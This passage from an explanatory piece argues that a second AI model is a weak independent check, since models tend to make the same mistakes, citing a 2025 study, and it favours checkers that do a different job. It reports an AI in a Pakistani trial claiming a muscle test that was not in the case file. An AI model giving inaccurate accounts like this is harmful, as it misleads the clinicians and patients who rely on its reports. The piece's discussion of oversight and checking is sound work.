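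A second model may not provide an independent check. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, in one large set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. A checker is more useful if it does a different job from the model it checks. In the Pakistani trial, a program that only compared the AI's claims with the case file could have flagged the muscle test, which wasn't in the file.
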